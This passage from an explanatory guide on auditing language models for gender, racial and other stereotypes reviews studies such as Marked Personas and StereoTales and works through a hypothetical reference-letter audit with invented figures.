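Most of these studies identify groups with labels such as "a bisexual character". Labels are clear, and for some groups they are the only practical option, but they also suggest that the group matters to the task. A model asked for a story about a lesbian may reasonably make her sexuality part of the plot. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, a 2025 study of how models describe themselves when playing members of different groups, found that words like "heritage" and "culture" were typical of the descriptions for all the non-White groups. It also reports that stereotyped descriptions became less common when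 the prompt used names or an interview format.

Labels cause a problem for groups that people rarely mention. For example, few users ask for "a heterosexual accountant", because they take heterosexuality for granted, so comparing that prompt with "a gay accountant" doesn't reproduce the difference that users see. The auditor should add a third prompt that just asks for an accountant, and record any gender or sexuality the model gives the character. If the model makes every unspecified accountant a straight man, it has a default that the labelled prompts would hide. Subbiah and colleagues used a similar design for their summaries, comparing prompts that stated the speaker's race and gender with prompts that did not.

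Indirect cues can also increase stereotyping. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested models on questions with too little information for a definite answer, and either named a person's group or implied it through associated characteristics. All eight open-weight models showed more bias when the group was implied. A plausible explanation is that naming the group makes a model cautious in a question about stereotypes, but gives it something to write about in a request for a description. Auditors should therefore test both kinds of cue in the task that users perform.

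A first name is the natural way to indicate gender in a request for a reference, but it conveys other things too. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill in blanks by choosing between pairs of first names, and collected 300,000 responses. Gender had the largest effect on the choices, followed by age, the popularity of the name and race, and the results varied greatly from sentence to sentence. If an auditor compares references for Dorothy and Jayden, the model may respond to their apparent ages as much as to their genders. Using dozens of names for each group, matched for popularity and typical year of birth, makes it much less likely that something else about the names causes a difference between women and men.

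## Deciding whether a difference is a harmful stereotype

Suppose an auditor has scored a thousand references like Maria's and David's, and found that women's references score higher on warmth and men's on competence. To call this a harmful stereotype, the auditor must make three claims: that the descriptions of the two groups differ, that the difference matches a stereotype, and that portraying a group this way harms it. The scores support only the first claim, and even that one is easy to misread.

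### What an average says about one text

A difference between averages can be very hard to notice in any single text. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for short bedtime stories that a relative or carer would tell to a daughter or a son, and kept 62,873 of them. Within each comparison, only the child's gender differed. Using the facet word lists by Nicolas and colleagues, they found that sons' stories had 13.0% more words for high ability and 18.9% more for high assertiveness than daughters' stories, but 14.4% fewer for high sociability. Words for high morality hardly changed (up 1.7%), so a single warmth score would have understated the difference in sociability.

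The researchers also counted words for agency (roughly, achievement and control) and communion (roughly, closeness to others). Sons' stories had 34.88 agency words per 1,000, and daughters' stories had 32.14. By the researchers' totals, a son's story averaged about 6.5 agency words and a daughter's about 6.0. Both kinds of word appeared in over 98% of stories for each gender. A parent reading one story therefore could not tell from a difference of half a word that the model treated the child differently.

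The usual argument for calling such a difference harmful is that the harm builds up over many texts. A child who heard one of these stories every night for a year would hear roughly 2,200 agency words as a daughter and about 185 more as a son. The balance between agency and communion words also tilted towards agency for sons in all 15 models with enough usable stories, and the tilt was statistically significant in 14 of them. The argument is a good reason to audit large numbers of texts, but it doesn't establish that 185 extra words a year affect a child.

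The same average can also come from different sets of stories. A gap of half a word could mean a slight shift in every story, or five extra words in one story out of ten. Some children get a noticeably different story in the second case, so an auditor should report how many texts show the pattern as well as the average. A similar balance between agency and communion words can also come from different word counts. GPT-4.1 used fewer communion words for sons than for daughters and about as many agency words, while Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and about as many communion words.

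These counts cover every character in a story, so they measure what kind of story a girl is likely to get rather than how the story portrays girls. Muthukumarana and colleagues add that word counts can show that a difference exists and that it matches a stereotype, but a claim about restricted opportunities needs evidence about what the characters do.

### When a difference is not a stereotype

Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* that "not every over-represented association is a stereotype." They argue that an evaluation should specify the group, the attribute, how the two are connected, who holds the belief, and where and when they hold it. For example, Christians are a minority in India but not in the United States, so the same sentence about Christians may need to be treated differently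 in the two countries.

Researchers' intuitions are a poor guide to whether a difference is a harmful stereotype. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 people which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with women or men. Only 13 objects, including handbags and ties, were stereotyped according to more than half of the people asked about them. Nobody picked keyboards, although earlier research had treated a program's tendency to wrongly detect keyboards in photographs of men as a stereotype. Auditors who measure warmth and competence have better evidence, because psychologists have surveyed people about how they see many groups on these two measures. Auditors still have to check that the survey covers the right country and is reasonably recent.

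A difference can also come from the prompt. If the nurses' biographies mention comforting patients and the accountants' biographies mention tax returns, warmer references for the nurses are not evidence of stereotyping. The prompts should therefore differ only in the person's group.

Davani and colleagues point out that some occupational stereotypes in language models match American census data, and that Hindus do often pray in temples, though describing all Hindus as temple-goers is a stereotype. A true average is a bad reason to describe a particular person that way, so accuracy about women in general does not justify how a model describes one woman in a reference letter. Accuracy is a better defence for a collection of stories, since an author may want the characters to resemble the population. The auditor should then compare the stories with the real proportions, because a model can exaggerate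 a real difference. Accuracy is a weak defence for differences in warmth, because a census records how many accountants are women but not how kind they are.

Comparing groups' scores can miss a stereotype as well as wrongly suggest one. For *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 short portraits of people of five ethnicities and three genders. They first counted words from a published list of stereotypes about Black Americans. GPT-3.5 used these words more often for White people than for Black people, because it called both "tall" and "athletic". A comparison based only on the list would therefore not have shown that GPT-3.5 applied these stereotypes specifically to Black people. The researchers then dropped the list and looked for any words that distinguished the groups.

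### Praise for surviving hardship

Their method resembles the odds ratio but is less prone to chance differences from rare words. It compares how often a word appears in portraits of one group and in portraits of a default group, uses the rest of the texts to estimate how common the word normally is, and keeps only statistically significant differences. The defaults are White people and men. To count for Black women, a word must be significantly more common in their portraits than in both those of White people and those of men.

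None of the distinctive words had a negative valence score, and the portraits averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yet the words that distinguished portraits of White people were plain details such as "blue" and "blonde", while those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate". "Culture" and "heritage" distinguished portraits of several other ethnic groups from those of White people. "Resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in portraits of Black women and other women of colour.

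This last pattern raises competence scores. When Ostrow and Lopez asked people and models for keywords about sexual and gender minorities, the answers included "courageous", "brave", "strength" and "resilient". Their method counted these words as competence, although, as they point out, the words also allude to discrimination. Similarly, "bravery" is a high-competence word in the longer word list that Fraser and colleagues used to test their axes. This classification is reasonable, since someone who carries on despite obstacles is good at carrying out intentions, but a high score doesn't show that a description is harmless.

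Cheng and colleagues give two reasons why describing Black women as resilient may be harmful. Praise for resilience implies that the person has had something to endure, so a model that keeps using the word for Black women presents hardship as part of being a Black woman. The praise also draws attention to the individual's strength and away from the conditions that make it necessary. The paper cites research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" with psychological distress, poor health and suicidal behaviour.

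That research concerns an expectation that women live with, and a link with poor health doesn't show that a machine-written portrait makes anyone ill. Cheng and colleagues also interpreted the words with the help of scholarship on race and the media, and did not ask Black women what they thought of the portraits. "Resilient" is sometimes an accurate compliment, as when an applicant's biography describes how she qualified as an accountant while recovering from a serious illness. The case for a stereotype is much stronger when the prompt mentions no hardship and the model adds it more often for one group than for another.

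Siy and Cheryan (2013) tested how people react to flattering stereotypes. Women heard that women are cooperative, and Asian Americans heard that Asians are good at maths. Both groups disliked the speaker, and the reaction was stronger in people who felt reduced to their group. For Asian Americans born outside the United States, feeling reduced to their group did not predict a negative reaction, so the effect may depend on culture. In a later study by the same researchers, Asian American men who were praised as ambitious because they were Asian were more likely to suspect that the speaker also thought Asians drive badly.

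The remarks in these experiments named the group, so the results apply better to generated texts that also name it, such as a portrait that begins "As a Black woman". Maria's reference doesn't mention women, so she would have to compare it with David's and many others to learn that her gender had shaped the program's praise. With texts like hers, any harm is more likely to come from what other readers conclude about the person described.

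### From reading a text to treating people differently

Auditors often rely on the BIAS map to connect scores with harm. Ostrow and Lopez, for example, argue that stereotyped portrayals can lead to further harm because people's behaviour towards a group is related to how warm and competent they think it is. But the map starts from perceptions people already have. It can predict what happens if generated text changes those perceptions, but not whether the text changes them.

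The scores are also on different scales. Homeless people drew contempt in the surveys because respondents placed them far below other groups on both dimensions. If a model writes flattering stories about everyone and bisexual characters score slightly lower than heterosexual ones, readers won't necessarily feel contempt for bisexual people.

Two sets of experiments have tested what exposure does, though neither used texts like Maria's reference. In *True and Moral by Repetition*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) used 40 favourable stereotypes, such as "Women are nurturing", that they selected from a list generated by ChatGPT. In their first experiment, 60 Americans saw 20 of the statements for two seconds each, then rated all 40 from 1 (completely false) to 6 (completely true). Statements they had already seen averaged 4.14, and new ones averaged 3.93.

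A second experiment, with 180 people and scales from 0 to 100, gave a similar result. Repeated statements scored 65.6 for truth and new ones 63.2. Half of the participants instead read about the drawbacks of judging people by stereotypes, then rated how wrong it would be to apply each statement to a new member of the group. Repetition lowered this rating from 44.2 to 42.1. A single extra encounter with a familiar stereotype made it seem slightly truer and more acceptable to use. The participants gave their ratings within minutes, and the statements were explicit generalisations. A story about one nurturing woman leaves readers to generalise for themselves, which could make its effect weaker, or stronger because they don't notice doing it.

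Wang and colleagues found no such change with pictures. They showed 600 people a page of image search results containing errors. Some people saw results where the program had wrongly detected ovens in photographs of women, which fits a stereotype. Others saw results where it had wrongly detected ovens in photographs of men or bowls in photographs of women. Afterwards, the three groups did not differ reliably in their beliefs about women, their attitudes, or how they tagged and captioned new images. The researchers suspect that real effects are too slow and diffuse for a short experiment to detect, and they may be right, but they can't confirm this from their results.

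People did object to the errors, however. In a separate study, 100 people rated from 0 to 9 how harmful they personally found different errors. Errors that fitted a stereotype scored 0.62 points higher than neutral ones. The gap was 1.06 points among women but only 0.18 among men, where it could have been chance.

In a follow-up with 300 people and more objects, women were more upset by errors that fitted a stereotype, such as a skirt wrongly detected on a woman, than by errors that broke one. Men were more upset by errors that broke a stereotype, and objected most to cosmetics and women's clothing detected on men. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the men's reaction comes from anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that developers should give less weight to reactions with those causes. Reported distress is evidence of harm, but someone still has to decide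 whether a complaint is a reason to change the program.

These gaps in the evidence matter more for some harms than for others. Fraser and colleagues, following the legal scholar Alexandra Timmer, distinguish three harms: denying people equal standing, distributing burdens and benefits unfairly, and causing distress. The last two are effects that experiments can test for. The first can occur without changing any reader's mind. If a program describes women as pleasant and men as able solely because of their gender, one can object that it treats them unequally even if nobody acts on its words. An auditor who relies on this objection should present it as a moral argument instead of citing the BIAS map.

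### What the two dimensions add to valence

A test of valence would work less well at almost every point in this argument. The portraits in *Marked Personas* would pass as uniformly flattering, with averages of 0.83 and 0.93 out of 1. The bedtime stories would probably pass too, because sons get more words for ability and assertiveness, which make up for getting fewer for sociability. Warmth and competence scores separate these two kinds of praise. The distinction matters in decisions such as hiring and promotion, where higher warmth ratings did not offset lower competence ratings for the working mothers described earlier.

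Fixing the dimensions in advance also makes it harder for the auditor to find a pattern first and explain afterwards why it is objectionable. Almost any two large collections of text differ in some words, and a determined reader can find something sinister in most of those differences. An auditor who predicts that women's references will score lower on competence can be shown to be wrong. However, this method only finds stereotypes that involve warmth or competence, so it misses earlier examples such as the beliefs that nurses are always women and that bankers are Jewish.

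### StereoTales: counting facts about characters

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI-testing company Giskard, avoid this limitation by not using psychological dimensions. They gave 23 models a single fact about a main character, such as a low income or a religion, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. The models invented the rest, writing about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words each across 79 possible facts and ten languages. Three language models then read each story and recorded 19 attributes of the character, including age, education, occupation and religion.

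To find associations, the researchers calculated the lift, which compares how common an attribute is among characters with a given fact and among all characters:

lift = P(attribute, given the fact) / P(attribute)

If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 12% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 0.12 / 0.05 = 2.4. The denominator comes from the model's own stories, not real-world data, so a high lift doesn't mean that a model exaggerates. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, and found 1,580 in stories from one language or all ten combined.

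A group of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated whether associations, written in plain language, reinforced a harmful stereotype. Each person rated 50 associations on a scale from 1 to 5. An association counted as harmful if its median rating, from about eight people, was at least 4.

Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 benign ones. Larger and more capable models did no better than the others. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. All 23 models tended to put non-binary characters in the arts and to give poor characters little education, and ten made rich characters Jewish more often than expected.

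The raters also judged whether each pattern was common in real life, as a separate question from whether it was harmful. On the project's web page, Le Jeune and colleagues explain why a pattern that is common in real life may or may not be harmful. Poverty and little schooling do go together, but a model that keeps giving poor characters little schooling can still add to the stigma of being poor. Old age and retirement also go together, but the page lists this as an association that people may consider harmless.

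The full table on that page shows that some verdicts were close. It lists associations as harmful with scores as low as 2.9, below the midpoint of the scale. This is possible if the scores are means, since five ratings of 4 and three of 1 have a median of 4 but a mean of about 2.9. The paper says its rule selects associations that people agree are harmful, but in this example three of the eight raters would have strongly disagreed. The paper also reports that 12 models gave Jewish characters jobs in finance, while the table gives nine for that association and 12 for the reverse, in which characters in finance were Jewish.

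About 90% of the raters were White, and all lived in one country. The researchers chose a uniform panel to get a consistent standard, and accept that it will have missed stereotypes that are hurtful elsewhere. This matters because roughly half of the harmful stereotypes found in individual models appeared in only one or two languages. For example, models tended to describe immigrants from Latin America as poorly educated when prompted in English. An audit in English alone would miss many of the harmful stereotypes that users of other languages read.

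Letting language models judge the harm would not solve the problem. The 23 models' average ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.62, but they were systematically lower for stereotypes about income, education, age, religion and immigration, and higher for gender stereotypes. The models therefore tended to underrate the harm of stereotypes about education and income, topics on which they also produced many of the harmful associations.

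The method can also attach an association to the wrong group. Stories in English linked Christian characters with little education, but the researchers suspect that the association was actually with working-class immigrants from Latin America. An audit that uses warmth and competence has the same weakness if a name or label also implies other characteristics.

StereoTales, the warmth and competence dimensions, and the search for distinctive words in *Marked Personas* detect different things. The table shows what each would probably detect in five patterns.

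| Pattern | Warmth and competence scores | StereoTales | Distinctive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are caring accountants, men brilliant ones | Detected | Missed, since the recorded facts are the same | Detected |
| Poor characters have little education | Detected as low ability if the text mentions it | Detected | Detected |
| Non-binary characters work in the arts | Missed | Detected | Detected |
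| Rich characters are Jewish | Missed | Detected | Detected if the text mentions religion |
| Black women are resilient | Counted as high competence | Missed | Detected |

The last column looks best, but a list of distinctive words doesn't show which ones matter. Someone has to interpret dozens of words for each group, and two people may do so differently. StereoTales is the only one of the three that asks people outside the research team to judge harm. Those raters saw a one-sentence summary of each pattern and did not read the stories, so their ratings measure disapproval of the pattern, not its effect on readers.

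### Why the opposite pole is a poor target

When an audit finds that a model describes women as warm and not very competent, one possible remedy is to push the scores the other way. Fraser and colleagues examined what this would mean in practice, using the anti-stereotypes in StereoSet. These are contrasting words, one for each stereotype, supplied by the workers who wrote the stereotypes.

Only 23% of the 895 words that people chose to contrast with a stereotype were its direct opposite. Another 30% reversed both warmth and competence, 21% reversed only warmth, and 17% reversed only competence. The choices often reveal a second stereotype. Workers typically described football players as dumb, but the contrasting word was usually "weak" rather than "smart", which suggests that they also thought of football players as strong. For Hispanic people, the contrast to "poor" was "hardworking", as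 if laziness explained the poverty.

Many of the contrasting words would make matters worse. The opposite of a caring mother is an uncaring one, and the workers' typical word was "hateful". Fraser and colleagues argue that the trouble with a mixed stereotype usually lies in its second half. The problem with "kind but feeble" is "feeble". They therefore propose keeping the most favourable word on one dimension and reversing only the most unfavourable word on the other:

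| Group | Mixed stereotype | Workers' typical contrast | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathers | kind but feeble | young | kind and strong |
| Mothers ("mommy") | caring but childish | uncaring | caring and mature |
| Engineers | intelligent but egotistical | dumb | intelligent and altruistic |
| Entrepreneurs | inventive but ruthless | lazy | inventive and compassionate |

The proposal has some support from psychology. The paper cites a comparison of 17 ways of reducing stereotypical thinking, in which methods that used counterexamples did best overall. But nobody had tested these particular phrases, and the researchers say that doing so would take a controlled experiment. The automatic procedure also produces some odd phrases. For software developers it produced "intelligent but unhealthy", which led to "intelligent and healthy", although health has nothing to do with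 warmth.

They also warn against turning the alternatives into new expectations that people have to meet. A grandfather may be frail, and a story that presents him as strong anyway implies that frailty is shameful. For some groups, the replacement description is already a stereotype. "Caring and strong", which sounds like an improvement for women in general, is close to the ideal that Cheng and colleagues criticise in portraits of Black women.

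Favourable words can also single a group out. In the GPT-3.5 portraits, "independent" was distinctive only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these words result from the developers' attempts to reduce bias. In conversation, people mention a quality when it is worth remarking on. Calling only women independent therefore suggests that independence is unusual in a woman, even though the word raises their competence score.

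Le Jeune and colleagues found that prompts prohibiting stereotypical characters tended to reduce harmful associations, while prompts encouraging diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

Changing a model's internals is not a simple fix either. Muthukumarana and colleagues could easily read the child's gender from the internal numbers of a small Llama model. But when they replaced those numbers with numbers from a prompt about a child of the other gender, the agency and communion words in the stories changed no more reliably than after a random disturbance of the same size.

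A description should depend on the information the model is given about the person, which is a more sensible target than equal or reversed scores. Muthukumarana and colleagues propose a similar principle for stories, that if a prompt doesn't include a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow what the characters can do or be. Scores may still differ if the prompts contain different information.

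### One reference from score to verdict

Suppose that an employer's program receives this information: Maria is a qualified accountant with eight years at the firm, she wrote a checking procedure that halved invoicing errors, and she trains two junior colleagues. It produces this sentence:

- Maria is a resilient and caring colleague who has overcome many challenges and always supports her team.

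The text would score high on both warmth and competence under a lexicon that counts "resilient" as competence. Its valence score would also be close to the maximum, so neither measure would suggest a problem.

The auditor then runs 500 letters with women's names and 500 with men's, using the same set of biographies for both. None of the biographies mentions hardship, and each contains one clear professional achievement. The invented results are:

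| | Women's letters | Men's letters |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of competence | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Letters that mention hardship or resilience | 24% | 6% |
| Letters that mention the achievement | 55% | 80% |

The letters differ in content even though their direction scores are equal. Maria's letter alone would not have proved anything, since 6% of the men's letters also mention hardship. Running her biography through the model a hundred times with her name and a hundred times with David's would show how much the name matters in her case.

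Next, the auditor checks each statement against the biography. Training two juniors is some basis for "supports her team" and perhaps for "caring". Nothing in the biography supports the letter's mention of challenges, and the letter leaves out the procedure that halved the errors. Both would be faults in a reference even if the program made them equally often for men.

The auditor has to look beyond gender to name the stereotype, because "Maria" may also suggest that the woman is Hispanic. Suppose hardship appears in 38% of letters for women with names common among Hispanic Americans, and in 10% of letters for other women. If the two sets are the same size, they average to the 24% in the table. The hardship finding is then mostly about Hispanic women, which fits the pattern in *Marked Personas*. The missing achievements may affect all women, and fit the older stereotype of women as warm but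 less competent. The auditor should report these as two findings, each with its own evidence.

If managers use the letters to decide on promotions, leaving out achievements could keep women from being promoted. The auditor can test this by showing managers two letters with the names hidden, only one of which mentions the achievement, and asking which candidate they would promote. Hispanic women in the profession are the people to ask whether the invented hardship is demeaning, and they may not all agree. At this stage, it is reasonable to conclude that the program stereotypes women in these references and is likely to harm them if the letters influence promotions, while harm from the remarks about hardship is plausible but unmeasured.

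The remedy doesn't require calling Maria brilliant or deleting "caring". The program should mention the checking procedure and leave out the challenges.

For others to check a verdict like this, the audit should report:

- the number of texts, prompts and names, and the share of texts that show each pattern, along with the average scores
- direction and prevalence for each dimension or facet, with the words behind any difference and some typical passages
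- what the prompts said about each person, and which statements in the output had no basis in them
- the stereotype that the difference is supposed to match, and the evidence of who holds it, where and when
- who judged the harm, how many of them belonged to the group, what they read and how far they disagreed
- what people will use the texts for, and whether anyone has measured effects on readers in that setting
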